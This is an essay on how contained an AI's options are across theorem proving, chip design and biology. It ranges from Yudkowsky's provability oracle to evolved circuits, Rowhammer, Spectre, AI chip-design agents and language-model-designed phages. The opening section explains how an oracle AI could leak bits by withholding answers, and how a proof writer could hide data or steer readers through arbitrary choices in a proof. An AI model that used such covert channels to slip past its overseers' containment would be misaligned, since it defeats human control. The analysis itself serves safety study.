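Yudkowsky's provability oracle is an imaginary AI meant to keep people almost completely out of the domain. Its only output is whether a given statement has a proof in Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, a standard set of axioms for mathematics. Someone enters a statement, the AI looks for a proof, and a trusted checker examines whatever it finds. If the proof passes, the machine reports "yes" without showing anyone the proof. Arbital's page on rich domains uses this oracle as its benchmark for an agent whose options are simple enough to contain.

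The checker prevents the AI from giving a false "yes", leaving it free only to withhold a true one. An observer can't tell whether silence means that no proof exists, that the AI failed to find one, or that it chose not to report it. One silence conveys little, but an AI that is asked a thousand questions could in principle send up to a thousand bits of information through its pattern of answers and silences. The people asking also decide what to do with each answer, so even this machine has some influence on the world, though people can state its limits exactly. The design also assumes that the AI can't act through its hardware or compromise the checker, and the faults of July and August are a reason to examine the second assumption closely.

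Showing the proof to people could let its writer pass them other information, because writing a long proof involves many choices that don't affect its validity. The writer can name a lemma one way or another, prove two facts in either order, or pick between equivalent arguments, and the kernel would accept every version. If each line of the Riemann proof allowed one two-way choice, its 17 million lines could carry 17 million bits, or about two megabytes, which is enough text for several novels.

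There is no sign that the Riemann proof contains a hidden message, but mathematicians will study it for years in the hope of finding new ideas, and an author could use even a flawless proof to change what readers believe or work on. An explanation in prose would give an AI far more room to do this than bare code does. An AI that only writes proofs is therefore much less contained than one that only reports that a proof exists. It is also far more useful, since most mathematicians want to know why a theorem is true.

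### Proofs about programs

The same method works for software. The statement describes what a program does, and the proof shows that the program does this on every input the statement covers. For a compression program, one such theorem is that compressing any data and then decompressing it returns the original data, provided the original fits within the output limit. Testing can cover only some of these inputs.

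kirancodes.me, a blog about formal verification, describes how ten AI agents built and proved a version of zlib, a common compression library. Later testing found no errors in the proven code but found two bugs outside the scope of the proofs. One let an attacker make the program unavailable, and nobody had written a specification that ruled this out. The other was a memory error in Lean's runtime, which the proofs assumed to be correct. Mathematics has the same two gaps, a missing statement and a fault in the surrounding software.

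AI is making such proofs much faster to produce. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* reports a 350-fold speed-up over manual verification in translating material from Rocq, another proof assistant, to Lean. People define once how to generate the specification for each task, and the AI can then complete any number of tasks without more human review. However, a mistake in that definition could affect every task.

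A proof about software holds only under the conditions in its statement, however easy proofs become to produce. For example, a proof might show that a program can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, as long as it runs as a single thread, meaning one sequence of instructions at a time. The proof wouldn't cover larger inputs or runs with several threads at once. It also wouldn't show that the program computes the right answer, since a program can return a wrong answer without misusing memory. Like any proof about software, it would assume that the chip carries out its instructions correctly.

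## Chip design: digital rules on a physical device

A proof checker runs on a silicon chip with up to billions of transistors. Each transistor is an analogue device whose voltage varies continuously and whose speed changes with temperature. Engineers make transistors behave like digital logic by following design rules that exclude most of what the silicon could physically do. If an AI follows these rules, its options are almost as well understood as those in theorem proving. In two experiments, researchers let a search program use real hardware without following the rules, and it found circuits that no engineer would have designed.

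### From a specification to a layout

Wong, Patel and Kundojjala (2026), in *The EDA Primer*, describe the route from an idea to a chip. A team first decides what the chip should do, how fast it should run and how much power it may use. Engineers then describe its behaviour in register-transfer-level code, or RTL, which specifies how data moves between registers (small stores of bits) on each tick of a clock. For example, two lines of RTL define a counter:

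```
always_ff @(posedge clk)
  count <= count + 1;
```

Each time the clock signal rises, the register *count* takes its old value plus one.

Verification, or checking that the design does what it should, can take up to 70% of a project's effort. Most of it is simulation. Engineers define the legal inputs, and a tool generates millions of them at random and compares the design's results with those of a reference model. For critical parts, such as the logic that protects a privileged register, engineers use formal tools that prove a property for every possible input. These tools run out of capacity on wide arithmetic circuits, so engineers have to rely on simulation there.

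A synthesis program then translates the RTL into a network of logic gates chosen from a library of ready-made layouts. An equivalence checker proves that the gates compute the same function as the RTL on every input, and engineers run it again after each later change. As with a proof checker, the result does not depend on the strategy that produced the gates.

Other programs place the gates, wire them together and export the layout, a file with the exact shapes on every layer of the chip. The factory uses this file to make masks, which work as stencils for patterning the silicon. A set of masks for an advanced process costs tens of millions of dollars, and the first chips usually arrive 8 to 12 weeks later. A firmware update can work around some mistakes, but to fix the rest, the company has to buy new masks and wait again.

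### How transistors come to behave like logic

A logic gate is a small group of transistors that pushes its output close to the supply voltage, which stands for 1, or close to zero volts, which stands for 0. This takes time, and on the way the voltage passes through values that stand for neither. The clock keeps these values from affecting the result. The chip stores bits in flip-flops, which read their inputs only at the clock edge, so a signal can wobble as much as it likes between edges if it settles in time. The condition is

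*T* ≥ *d* + *s*

where *T* is the time between ticks, *d* is the delay along the slowest path from one flip-flop to the next, and *s* is the setup time, for which an input must be steady before the edge. At 5 GHz, *T* is 0.2 nanoseconds, so a path that needs 0.2 nanoseconds leaves no margin at all. The input must also stay steady for a short hold time after the edge. If every path meets both conditions, engineers can forget about voltages and calculate with ones and zeros.

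The delay *d* varies because transistors differ from one wafer to the next and slow down when the voltage drops. The factory therefore supplies figures for a range of "corners", which are combinations of manufacturing variation, voltage and temperature. A design for 0.75 volts might have corners at 0.675 and 0.825 volts. Consumer chips might cover 0 to 105 °C, while automotive chips need to cover −40 to 125 °C. The design has to meet its timing requirements even at the slow corner.

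The last checks before manufacture are called sign-off. One program checks the layout against the factory's design rules, such as the minimum width of a wire and the minimum gap between two shapes. For advanced processes, the rule manual can exceed 1,000 pages. Another program works out which circuit the shapes form and compares it with the intended one. Others check the timing of every path and whether enough voltage reaches every transistor.

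Engineers therefore build physical closure into a chip by leaving margins wide enough that the omitted physics makes no difference. They also have to maintain it. As a new process matures, the factory measures real silicon and issues extra rules for layouts that turned out to cause trouble, which is partly why the manual is long.

### A circuit that evolved without the rules

In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1996), Adrian Thompson described what a search program did with a chip when he removed these restrictions. He used a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose gates and connections a computer can set by writing bits into its memory. The search program used a 10 by 10 corner of the chip's 64 by 64 cells. Each cell could compute any logical function of two inputs and some of three, and could exchange signals with its four neighbours. The corner was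 set by 1,800 bits, 18 per cell, so it had about 10⁵⁴² possible configurations.

The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by outputting 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. Thompson provided no components outside the chip and no clock to time the input, which would have made the task trivial. Each cell responds within a few nanoseconds, but the tones repeat every millisecond and every tenth of a millisecond. The circuit therefore had to measure periods about five orders of magnitude longer than the delay of its own parts, which many people thought was impossible.

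Thompson used a genetic algorithm, a search method that imitates natural selection. It began with 50 random strings. The computer loaded each one onto the real chip and played it five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, while an analogue circuit added up the output voltage over each burst. The score was proportional to

| *k*₁ × (sum of the 1 kHz readings) − *k*₂ × (sum of the 10 kHz readings) |

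with the constants *k*₁ and *k*₂ set so that a circuit that merely copied its input to its output would score zero. The best string passed unchanged into the next generation. The other 49 came from parents that the algorithm chose with a bias towards high scores, sometimes splicing two together and flipping an average of 2.7 bits in each.

None of the first 50 circuits showed any ability to do the task, and the best of them output a constant 5 volts. After 220 generations, the best circuit was roughly copying its input. By generation 1,400, its output was mostly high for one tone and mostly low for the other, though the waveforms looked very strange. Thompson wrote that the waveforms at generation 2,550 would seem "utterly absurd to a digital designer". The last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100. The 5,000 generations took two to three weeks, nearly all of it spent testing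 circuits for five seconds each.

To find out which cells mattered, Thompson held the outputs of as many as he could constant without harming the circuit's performance, which left 32 working cells. Some of these had no connected path to the circuit's output, yet the circuit performed worse when he held them constant. One of them had a large effect even though no neighbouring cell used its result. He suggested that these cells influenced the others through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling, but he didn't establish which.

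An engineer who reviewed the circuit diagram would have deleted those cells as useless and broken the circuit. This comes close to Yudkowsky's strong uncontainability, in which people fail to recognise an effective strategy even when they see it. The agent was a simple program with no knowledge of electronics, and it succeeded because it tested every candidate on real silicon. Thompson explains that a human designer can't do the equivalent on paper, because that would mean solving equations for how all the pieces of metal and silicon interact at once. Engineers instead divide a system into parts they can understand and restrict how those parts interact.

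The circuit also depended on the conditions in which it had evolved. It worked perfectly across the 10-degree range of laboratory temperatures during the run, but its output became unsteady when Thompson warmed the chip to 43 °C or cooled it to 23.5 °C. When he loaded the same configuration onto a different part of the chip, its score fell by about 7%. Another circuit from the population worked almost perfectly there, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance.

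No configuration could damage the chip, however. All its internal connections ran in one direction, so two outputs could not be joined to cause a short circuit. Thompson could therefore let the algorithm try any of the 10⁵⁴² configurations without checking them first. The possible settings were completely known, but nobody could have predicted from them how the circuit would behave. A guarantee against one bad outcome is useful even when the options are otherwise poorly understood, provided that outcome is the one people are worried about.

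### A circuit that became a radio

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Jon Bird and Paul Layzell, 2002) reported a similar experiment with a stranger result. The task was to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady repeating signal. Engineers normally set an oscillator's frequency with a capacitor, but Layzell supplied only 10 transistors and a board of programmable switches to connect them.

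A random network of transistors almost never oscillates, so scoring frequency alone would not have guided the search. Layzell therefore also rewarded stronger output, even if it was only noise. Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1% of the target frequency.

Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They amplified radio signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory, and the signals were steady enough over the two-millisecond measurement to pass for stable oscillation. The circuits relied on two things that nobody had listed as components: the circuit board, whose copper tracks served as the aerial, and an open switch, which supplied the very high electrical resistance that a receiver needs.

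The successful oscillators also had odd dependencies. When the experimenters replaced the transistors with nominally identical ones, the frequency changed by as much as 30%. Some circuits stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. In earlier experiments, Layzell had found circuits that worked only while an oscilloscope was attached, because they used the instrument as a path to zero volts.

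The radio depended on two gaps. The score rewarded a strong signal without requiring the circuit to generate it, and the room contained signals to pick up. A simulation would have closed the second gap. Bird and Layzell point out that people who write a simulation include only the parts of the environment they think are relevant, so a simulated circuit can't discover radio unless somebody has programmed radio waves into it. Savage's decision table was weak because it couldn't show a missing row. The same limit offers some protection when an agent can act only within the table, because the agent can't take the missing option either.

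This protection ends when somebody builds the circuit. Layzell's team also simulated the evolved oscillators with all the stray capacitance they expected in the real circuit, but the simulations failed to oscillate.

### Rowhammer and Spectre

Thompson and Layzell had deliberately abandoned the design rules. Rowhammer and Spectre are effects in ordinary commercial chips that had passed all their checks.

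Rowhammer affects DRAM, the main memory of almost all computers, which stores each bit as an electric charge in cells arranged in rows. In the digital model, reading one row has no effect on any other, but in real chips, rapidly opening and closing a row many times can disturb the charge in nearby rows and flip their bits. A program can therefore change data it has no permission to access.

*Retrospective* (Mutlu, 2023) reports that some people in the industry knew about the problem by 2012. Mutlu's group submitted the first thorough study in 2013, had it rejected, and published it in 2014. According to *RowHammer* (2016), they found the errors in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested, and the oldest affected module dated from 2010. Google researchers built a working attack in 2015. Manufacturers added defences to the next generation of memory and described it as free of Rowhammer, but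 Mutlu and others disproved this claim in 2020.

Rowhammer has become worse as memory cells have shrunk. *Memory-Centric Computing* (2025) describes experiments in which the number of accesses needed to flip a bit in the same row changed unpredictably over time. In 2025, Google and researchers at ETH Zurich got past the defences of DDR5, the current standard for desktop memory. Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem* concludes that existing defences make attacks harder but don't prevent them. Under an approved new standard, memory will count the accesses to every row, but current systems lack this feature. In 2026, two teams showed that the same effect in graphics card memory could give an attacker control of the whole computer, according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026).

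Models of Rowhammer are improving, though slowly. Some simulators just count accesses and flip a bit at a fixed threshold, which ignores the effects of timing and of the data in neighbouring cells. Twelve years after the first study of Rowhammer, *A Principled Architecture-Level Error Model* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presented a model built from the underlying physics and tested on 24 memory modules from five manufacturers. Its predictions of how many accesses it takes to flip a bit were within 15% of the measured number in 94.4% of cases.

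The Spectre attack, made public in January 2018, exploits the way modern processors save time by guessing which instructions they will need next and running them early. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but any data it fetched in the meantime may remain in the cache, a small fast memory. A program can detect this by timing later memory accesses, and can use it to infer another program's secrets.

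A processor with this weakness still gives the right answer to every instruction. *Global Microprocessor Correctness in the Presence of Transient Execution* (2025) explains that designers generally call a processor correct if it conforms to its instruction set, the published description of what each instruction does. That description covers results but not traces in the cache, so the chips met a specification that omitted something people cared about. Unlike Rowhammer, Spectre involves no poorly understood physics, because the designers built both the cache and the guessing themselves.

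Spectre is still a problem. In April 2026, AMD (2026) responded to one report by saying that its existing guidance remained effective. That August, Privacy Guides' *Spectre is Back* (2026) covered a different attack that worked on Intel and AMD chips with all modern defences against one Spectre variant switched on. Both companies confirmed the behaviour. Some leaks arise only when several guessing mechanisms interact, and according to *Detecting speculative leaks with compositional semantics* (2026), researchers still lack a precise definition of security they can extend to each new mechanism.

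### AI systems that design processors

*Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) reports that an AI agent of the same name, from the company Verkor, designed a complete processor core in 12 hours. The team gave the agent a 219-word brief for a simple processor that runs the basic instructions of RISC-V, an open instruction set. The agent also had manuals, standard design tools and Spike, a program that simulates how a RISC-V processor should behave.

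The agent first wrote a design proposal and reviewed it. It then wrote and tested each module, assembled the processor and compared its behaviour with Spike's on the same programs. When the processor wrote a wrong value to a register, the agent traced the error to an instruction that should have been cancelled after a jump. Once the tests passed, the agent used timing reports to speed up the design.

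The design reached 1.48 GHz, short of its 1.6 GHz target, and scored about as well on a standard benchmark as a low-power Intel laptop chip from 2011. These figures come from simulation and timing analysis. Verkor has a finished layout but hasn't manufactured the chip. The layout uses ASAP7, an academic model of a 7-nanometre process that no factory runs.

The design contained nothing unfamiliar to human engineers. The agent chose a type of fast multiplier that skilled designers know, and it rediscovered how an early commercial processor family handled branches. All its feedback came from tools that model clocked logic, so it could not have used stray radio signals or coupling through the power wiring. An AI in this position could still exploit errors in its tools and produce a design that works only in simulation.

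The brief was a weaker safeguard than the tools. Without its limit on average clock cycles per instruction, the agent sometimes produced a processor that handled branches much worse. The underlying models also made conceptual errors, such as predicting that fewer dependent lines of code would make a shorter path on the chip, which the timing reports corrected. Krishna and colleagues conclude that experienced human architects remain critical.

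Some people in the industry objected that the models might have seen open RISC-V designs in training, a point the team considers specious. Their second system answers the objection better, because they knew of no existing hardware for the task it was given. *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes the result, an accelerator for a compression algorithm that Google announced in March 2026. The system worked for 80 hours from the algorithm's research paper and a short brief, and produced a design with 5,129 arithmetic units mapped onto a programmable chip. The full-system test used only short inputs because the team lacked servers. The team names human review as the main bottleneck, so people already struggle to check designs as fast as the system makes them.

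This ability is no longer expensive. Hsu (2026), in *From Natural Language to a 1.55 GHz Verified GDS on ASAP7*, produced a comparable core on one workstation with a publicly available model. Four runs took 2 hours and 34 minutes in total and used $9.80 worth of computing.

Cadence, one of the three main suppliers of chip-design software, went further in its marketing. At the Computex trade fair in 2026, it announced that its ChipStack agent had reached "Level-5 autonomy", meaning that it carries out complex design and verification work by itself (I-Connect007, 2026). According to the announcement, the agent reads the specification, writes RTL, plans and runs tests, judges the results and decides what to do next. Engineers can inspect and guide it, and they supervise outcomes instead of individual tasks. Cadence expected early customers to get these features in the second half of 2026.

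The term describes how many steps the agent takes without a prompt. Cadence doesn't list manufacture among the agent's tasks, and the agent runs in a sandbox that controls its access to tools and data. Cadence also ties the agent's decisions to the company's established simulation and sign-off software. So an agent can be at the highest level on this scale and still have quite narrow options. The claim would mean something very different for an agent with access to a laboratory or to the factory's ordering system.

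### How often the first chip works

The first chip back from the factory is rarely good enough to sell, so the rules and checks don't capture everything that matters. In Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), 5% of respondents who work on custom chips reported success with first silicon, down from 14.4% in 2024. The others needed at least one revised version before production.

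According to Siemens, about 30% of projects had succeeded first time over two decades, and the figure fell to 24% in 2022. In 2024, the survey began to recruit people through a sample provider instead of industry mailing lists, and Siemens' *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* (2026) warns against comparing exact figures across that change. Siemens' summary of the findings puts the 2026 sample at 320 people on custom chip projects, so 5% is about 16 people. Many respondents worked on processors and AI accelerators, which are among the hardest chips to get right. Siemens also sells verification tools, so it benefits when customers worry about verification.

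The 5% figure greatly overstates how much the rules miss. Wong and colleagues note that most teams plan for several versions, and a company may revise a working chip to make it faster. In the 2022 survey, the leading cause of new versions was a flaw in the logic, which the digital model covers completely. The engineers had never simulated the case that went wrong, because there are too many possible cases to simulate them all.

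Respondents in 2026 also blamed power, clocking, firmware and security, and these causes point to real gaps. Siemens' *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) describes chips in which each block is correct, the formal properties pass and the software runs on an emulator, but the product still fails because of how the parts interact under real conditions. Siemens hasn't established why the success rate fell and doesn't publish how many failures come from effects outside the model.

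### Scores for logic, analogue circuits and devices in use

Chip design needs three sets of scores because the evidence differs so much between a design on a screen and a chip in a computer.

| | Formal rules | Physical closure | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital logic | High: programs can check the function, timing and layout | High while the margins hold | Low: people write the specification and review the result |
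| Analogue circuits | Medium: equations and layout rules exist, but behaviour is continuous | Low to medium: stray effects can change the output | Low |
| Finished device in use | Medium: the instruction set defines results but omits side effects | Medium: most programs never meet the gaps, but an attacker can look for them | Medium to high: people choose the programs, and some of them attack |

Digital logic ranks just below theorem proving. Equivalence checking gives nearly the same kind of guarantee as a proof checker, but whether that guarantee holds for the physical chip depends on margins that engineers have to measure and sometimes get wrong.

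The score for analogue circuits rests mainly on two experiments that looked for unusual behaviour. Conventional analogue design would probably score better on physical closure, because designers avoid circuits that depend on other equipment in the room, such as a soldering iron. Analogue circuits get a medium score for formal rules because their results depend so much on exact values. The voltage in an analogue circuit is often the result itself, so a small error that a digital gate can tolerate would change the result.

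For the finished device, human involvement matters mostly because of attackers. Rowhammer rarely affects people running ordinary software, just as the faults in Lean's kernel rarely affected honest mathematicians, but it becomes an option for someone who searches for it.

An AI's row depends on what it has access to. Design Conductor wrote code and received reports from simulators, so it belongs in the first row. If its makers let it test designs on real programmable chips and keep whatever scored best, it would move to the second row, alongside Thompson's algorithm. An AI that can run its own programs on a computer belongs in the third row, even if its job is to write digital logic.

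## Biology: known chemistry and unknown functions

Biologists know the alphabet of DNA and the laws of chemistry that every cell obeys, but they can rarely compute what a new gene will do, the way an engineer can for a digital circuit before it is made. They mostly have to find out by experiment what a sequence does in a cell, a body or an ecosystem. An AI that designs proteins or drugs therefore takes actions that people can describe exactly but whose effects they often can't predict.

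### From a sequence to a function

DNA has four letters, A, C, G and T. A cell reads a gene three letters at a time, and each triplet stands for "stop" or for one of 20 amino acids, the links in a protein chain. For example, ATG AAA TGG gives methionine, lysine and tryptophan. A short program can translate any gene, so the genetic code looks rather like the rules of chess, but it has exceptions. TGA means "stop" in the gut bacterium *E. coli* but tryptophan in mycoplasmas, a group of very small bacteria, so the same gene can produce a longer protein in one cell than in another.

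The chain then folds into a shape, which affects what other molecules it binds or changes. AI programs such as AlphaFold predict these shapes well enough to be useful for design, though with significant limits (Nielsen, *Which Future?*, 2026). But knowing the shape is not enough to predict the function. Swapping one amino acid in haemoglobin causes sickle-cell disease, because the altered molecules clump together when oxygen runs low. The swap is visible in the sequence, but predicting the disease also requires knowing how the molecules interact inside a red blood cell and what happens when stiffened cells enter a narrow blood vessel.

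The number of possible proteins is enormous. A chain of 100 amino acids has 20 options at each position, which gives

20¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1.3 × 10¹³⁰

sequences. Longo, Montévil and Kauffman (2012), in *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere*, imagine all 10⁸⁰ particles in the universe making proteins, each finishing one every Planck time (about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds). At that absurd rate, they would get through every chain of 100 in about 80 days. But chains of 200 would take them around 10¹¹⁹ times the age of the universe. Longo and colleagues give 10³⁹ for this, which seems to come from counting pairs of particles instead of single ones. Their conclusion holds with either figure: most possible proteins will never exist.

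The lack of general laws about what proteins do is a bigger problem than the size of the space, which isn't the main problem in chess either. Thermodynamics does set some bounds that hold for every sequence. An enzyme, a protein that speeds up a reaction, can't change the balance at which that reaction settles unless it also draws energy from another reaction. This bound is as firm as the one on turning lead into gold. But no similar law covers most of what people want to know about a protein, such as whether it will poison someone.

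### A cell stripped to its essentials

In 2016 the J. Craig Venter Institute (JCVI), an American genomics institute, announced a bacterium called JCVI-syn3.0. Its makers had started from a mycoplasma and removed nearly every gene it could do without. JCVI's *First Minimal Synthetic Bacterial Cell* reports that its genome has 531,560 pairs of DNA letters and 473 genes, making it the smallest of any organism that can copy itself. *Design and synthesis of a minimal bacterial genome* (2016) reports that 149 of those genes had unknown functions, which the researchers had not expected.

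The makers had chosen the genes by testing, so they knew that removing almost any one of them would stop or slow the cell's growth. But they didn't know why the cell needed 149 of them, nearly a third. Those genes are like the two unlabelled switches on the control panel.

Biologists have since explained many of these genes, but the counts are easy to misread because the line between vaguely understood and unknown is partly a matter of judgement. Mushegian, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0, an engineered derivative of Mycoplasma mycoides*, split the original unknowns into 84 genes whose products biologists could describe in general terms, for example as some type of enzyme, and about 65 whose functions were entirely unknown. *Essential metabolism for a minimal cell* counts 79 genes without even a broad category. A few years after the cell's publication, BioWorld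 reported that the total number of unknowns had fallen to between 85 and 100.

In August 2026, Mushegian and colleagues found likely relatives for 16 of the 56 proteins that still had no useful description, leaving 40. The 56 come from the group of about 65 complete mysteries, which has shrunk much more slowly than the nearly three-quarters drop wrongly implied by comparing the remaining 40 with the original 149.

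The 16 results are also computer predictions, and they leave a lot unsettled. Mushegian and colleagues suggest that one essential membrane protein carries sugar into the cell, or possibly the building blocks of DNA. A different method predicts that it carries niacin. Several other proteins look like enzymes that have lost the parts they would need to work, yet the cell dies or grows poorly without them. One of these is related to a bacterial toxin. Disabling a gene can disturb neighbouring genes, which may explain some of these cases, but Mushegian and colleagues don't think it explains the toxin-related protein.

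Not knowing what genes do has practical effects. The original minimal cell often grew into long filaments instead of dividing neatly, which its makers could not foresee when they removed genes from it. Researchers restored normal division by returning a set of seven genes, and JCVI says the roles of five were completely unknown before that work. Even in *E. coli*, one of the most studied living things, almost 20% of essential genes serve completely unknown functions, according to *Essentialome-Wide Multigenerational Imaging Reveals Mechanistic Origins of Cell Growth Laws*.

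Reasoning can fill some of the gaps. Danchin and Fang (2016), in *Unknown unknowns*, propose looking at the cell as an engineer would, by asking what jobs any such machine needs done and then looking for genes that might do them. This works for jobs an engineer would think of, but it helps less with a part that evolved for some other use and was kept because it happened to work.

Simulation has advanced further than the gene counts would suggest. In *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D*, Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues (2026) simulated the full life cycle of JCVI-syn3A, a slightly larger successor, from DNA replication to cell division. The simulation took six days to run, and the simulated cycle was on average within two minutes of the real 105-minute cycle, according to the University of Illinois' *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides*. However,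 the model averages the behaviour of molecules instead of following every atom, and the team used measurements of real cells to constrain the simulated cell's growth. Reproducing the timing of a cell that has already been measured is weak evidence that the model could predict what a new gene would do.

### Viruses written by a language model

A genome language model learns from DNA sequences much as a chatbot's model learns from text, and can then write new sequences. In 2025, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation, used two such models, Evo 1 and Evo 2, to write whole genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, by King, Driscoll and colleagues, describes the work and was published in *Science* in August 2026.

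The template was ΦX174, a harmless laboratory phage with 5,386 DNA letters and 11 genes. Several of its genes overlap, so changing one letter may alter more than one protein. Standard gene-finding software identifies at most 7 of the 11 genes. There are about 10³²⁴³ possible sequences of this length, and a random one would almost certainly do nothing.

The models generated thousands of genomes, and the team tested 285, of which 16 worked, or about one in 18. Arc Institute's *How We Built the First AI-Generated Genomes* (2025) reports that each working genome differed from its nearest natural relative by 67 to 392 mutations, and that 13 contained mutations found in no known natural sequence. The most distant would count as a new species under some definitions. Plenty of Room's *Is the age of generative biology here?* adds that designs closer to ΦX174 worked more often, so the models seem to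 capture what works near a natural genome much better than what works further from it.

One of the 16, phage Evo-Φ36, unexpectedly packages its DNA with a protein from a distant relative called G4. The G4 protein has 25 amino acids where the ΦX174 one has 38, and earlier engineers had tried this exchange and failed. Electron microscopy showed that the shorter protein sits at a different angle in the virus's shell. Arc Institute credits the model with coordinating changes elsewhere in the genome that made the exchange work. That may be right, but a single success among 285 attempts could also be luck.

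A human reviewer who knew about the failed attempts would have had good reason to reject the design of Evo-Φ36 before it was tested. Thompson's evolved circuit posed the same difficulty, since its apparently useless cells turned out to matter. The phage is more worrying in one respect, because the model proposed it without experimenting on any real virus. The model had learned regularities in DNA that nobody has written down, so the AI's ability to find working options grew faster than people's ability to judge them.

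People could still limit one kind of harm without predicting what each design would do, as with the chip that no configuration could short-circuit. The team wanted phages that would infect only particular bacteria, and all 16 grew only in *E. coli* C and a related strain, not in six others. Arc Institute had also left viruses that infect humans out of the training data. But the limit on which bacteria the phages infect is based on tests of eight strains, so it is weaker than the chip's limit, which follows from its wiring.

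The phages also kept changing after the model had designed them. When the team tested a mixture of them on three strains of *E. coli* that resist ΦX174, the mixture overcame all three, while ΦX174 alone failed. The phages that overcame the resistance combined pieces of two or three of the AI's designs, in combinations that neither the model nor the researchers had designed. Unlike a chip layout, organisms can change after they are released, so a list of them can be out of date within days.

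The work could lead to treatments for infections that antibiotics no longer cure. Scientific American's *AI just created a virus not found in nature* reports that Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke, public health researchers at Johns Hopkins University, responded with a warning and called for new oversight of the technology. Testing will probably remain the slow step for larger genomes. According to CAS, the number of designs that people must build and screen rises far faster with genome length than the cost of modelling.

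### AI-run laboratories and AI-designed drugs

In the phage project, people decided which designs to build and test. In an AI-run laboratory, the AI chooses an experiment, robots carry it out, and the AI uses the measurements to choose the next one. Thompson's search program worked the same way on its chip, so such a laboratory would probably find molecules that work for reasons nobody knows.

A person can still inspect the limits on the AI's options, because the robots can combine only what is in the stockroom, using only the machines connected to them. Supervisors who worry about a reagent can remove it. If the AI can order new materials by itself, the stockroom no longer limits it.

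A drug has to work in the human body, where conditions are far less controlled. On 9 September 2026, Insilico Medicine dosed the first patient in a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that it found with AI. Insilico calls this the first Phase 3 trial of a drug found with generative AI. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well.

Roughly nine in ten drug candidates that enter human trials are never approved, even though they did well in cells and animals. Many fail in Phase 2, typically the first serious test of whether a drug helps patients. Chemists know the structure of each candidate, often down to the position of every atom, but still can't calculate what it will do in a sick person. AI may improve the odds, but one drug entering Phase 3 is not enough evidence that it has.

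Trials are a way of managing this ignorance. Doctors begin with a few people and low doses, and they enlarge the group only if the results allow it. If something goes wrong, they stop the drug, and in most cases the body clears it. Rare harms can get through all the same. If a side effect strikes one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives the drug to 1,000 people has less than a 10% chance of seeing even one case:

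1 − (1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095

A trial would need about 30,000 people for a 95% chance of observing at least one case of a side effect that occurs in 1 in 10,000 people. A drug can therefore pass every honestly run test and still have effects that nobody has listed.

### Could anyone list the possibilities in advance?

The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman, with Giuseppe Longo and Maël Montévil, argues that nobody could list biological functions in advance, however much data they had. If they are wrong, these gaps in our knowledge might only reflect a temporary shortage of data.

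Longo and colleagues begin their argument by explaining what a function is. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping sound. Pumping is its function because it keeps the animal alive, and the sound is a side effect. But a side effect can become a function when circumstances change. Their example is the swim bladder, which lets a fish hover at a chosen depth. On their account, it evolved from the lungs of lungfish after water got into some of them, leaving a sac that held both air and water. Once swim bladders existed, a worm or bacterium could evolve to live inside one, a way of life that had not existed before.

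Longo and colleagues argue that nobody could name all the changes of this kind that might happen to humans in the next three million years. That would require listing every environment in which a part might prove useful, and nobody could ever know that the list was complete. They conclude that the uses of a part are indefinite and have no natural order, so no algorithm can list them. Physicists can state all the possible positions and speeds of a planet before they calculate its path, but on this view biologists can't write equations for evolution at all, because they don't know which quantities will matter.

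Kauffman and the computer scientist Andrea Roli go further in *Is the Emergence of Life an Expected Phase Transition* (2024), arguing that no mathematics based on set theory, which is nearly all mathematics, can deduce how life will evolve. They start from the rule that two sets are equal if and only if they have the same members. Nobody can list the uses of a screwdriver or of an engine block, so nobody can prove that the two sets of uses are identical.

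This last step looks wrong. Mathematicians work with many sets whose members no procedure can list. For example, no algorithm can produce a complete list of the programs that run forever, a result that goes back to Alan Turing, yet people prove theorems about the set of those programs. The rule about equal sets defines equality but doesn't require that anyone be able to check it.

Mathematics can also handle concepts with blurred edges, which matters because Kauffman could reply that "use" is such a concept, whereas a program either stops or doesn't. *Towards a logic of affordances* (Gruszczyński, Menchón and colleagues, 2025) treats a possible action as a relation between an actor, an object and an environment, each with stated properties. To dunk a basketball, for instance, a player needs enough height and agility, a suitable ball and a court with a hoop. One of the paper's tables describes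 nine people by height and agility alone. Two are 190 cm tall with low agility, so the table doesn't distinguish them. If one can perform some action and the other can't, the method represents the uncertainty exactly by classing both as people who possibly can.

Somebody still has to choose the properties. A table of players' height and agility leaves out a broken wrist, just as Savage's table for the omelet had no row for an act the cook hadn't thought of. Gruszczyński and colleagues have shown that mathematics can describe possible uses once people know what matters. But they haven't refuted Kauffman's better point, that people may not know what matters until afterwards.

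Longo and colleagues also argue from the vast number of possible proteins that the universe will never make. This supports their view that history matters, since evolution can explore only a tiny part of the space, but it doesn't show that the space can't be defined. Players will never reach most chess positions either, yet ten clauses cover them all. Longo and colleagues partly concede this when they discuss glass, which never explores all its possible arrangements even though physicists can describe them in a fixed space. They also concede that physics could in principle explain an existing heart.

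In *Stuart Kauffman's Metaphysics of the Adjacent Possible*, van der Merwe raises a philosophical objection. Kauffman presumably doesn't believe that anything could evolve, so something must separate real possibilities from imaginary ones. Van der Merwe considers natural law, human intuition and nothing at all as candidates, and argues that each conflicts with another part of Kauffman's theory. If natural law separates them, as seems most likely, it also limits every future organism, including those nobody can describe, so no animal will ever run without a source of energy.

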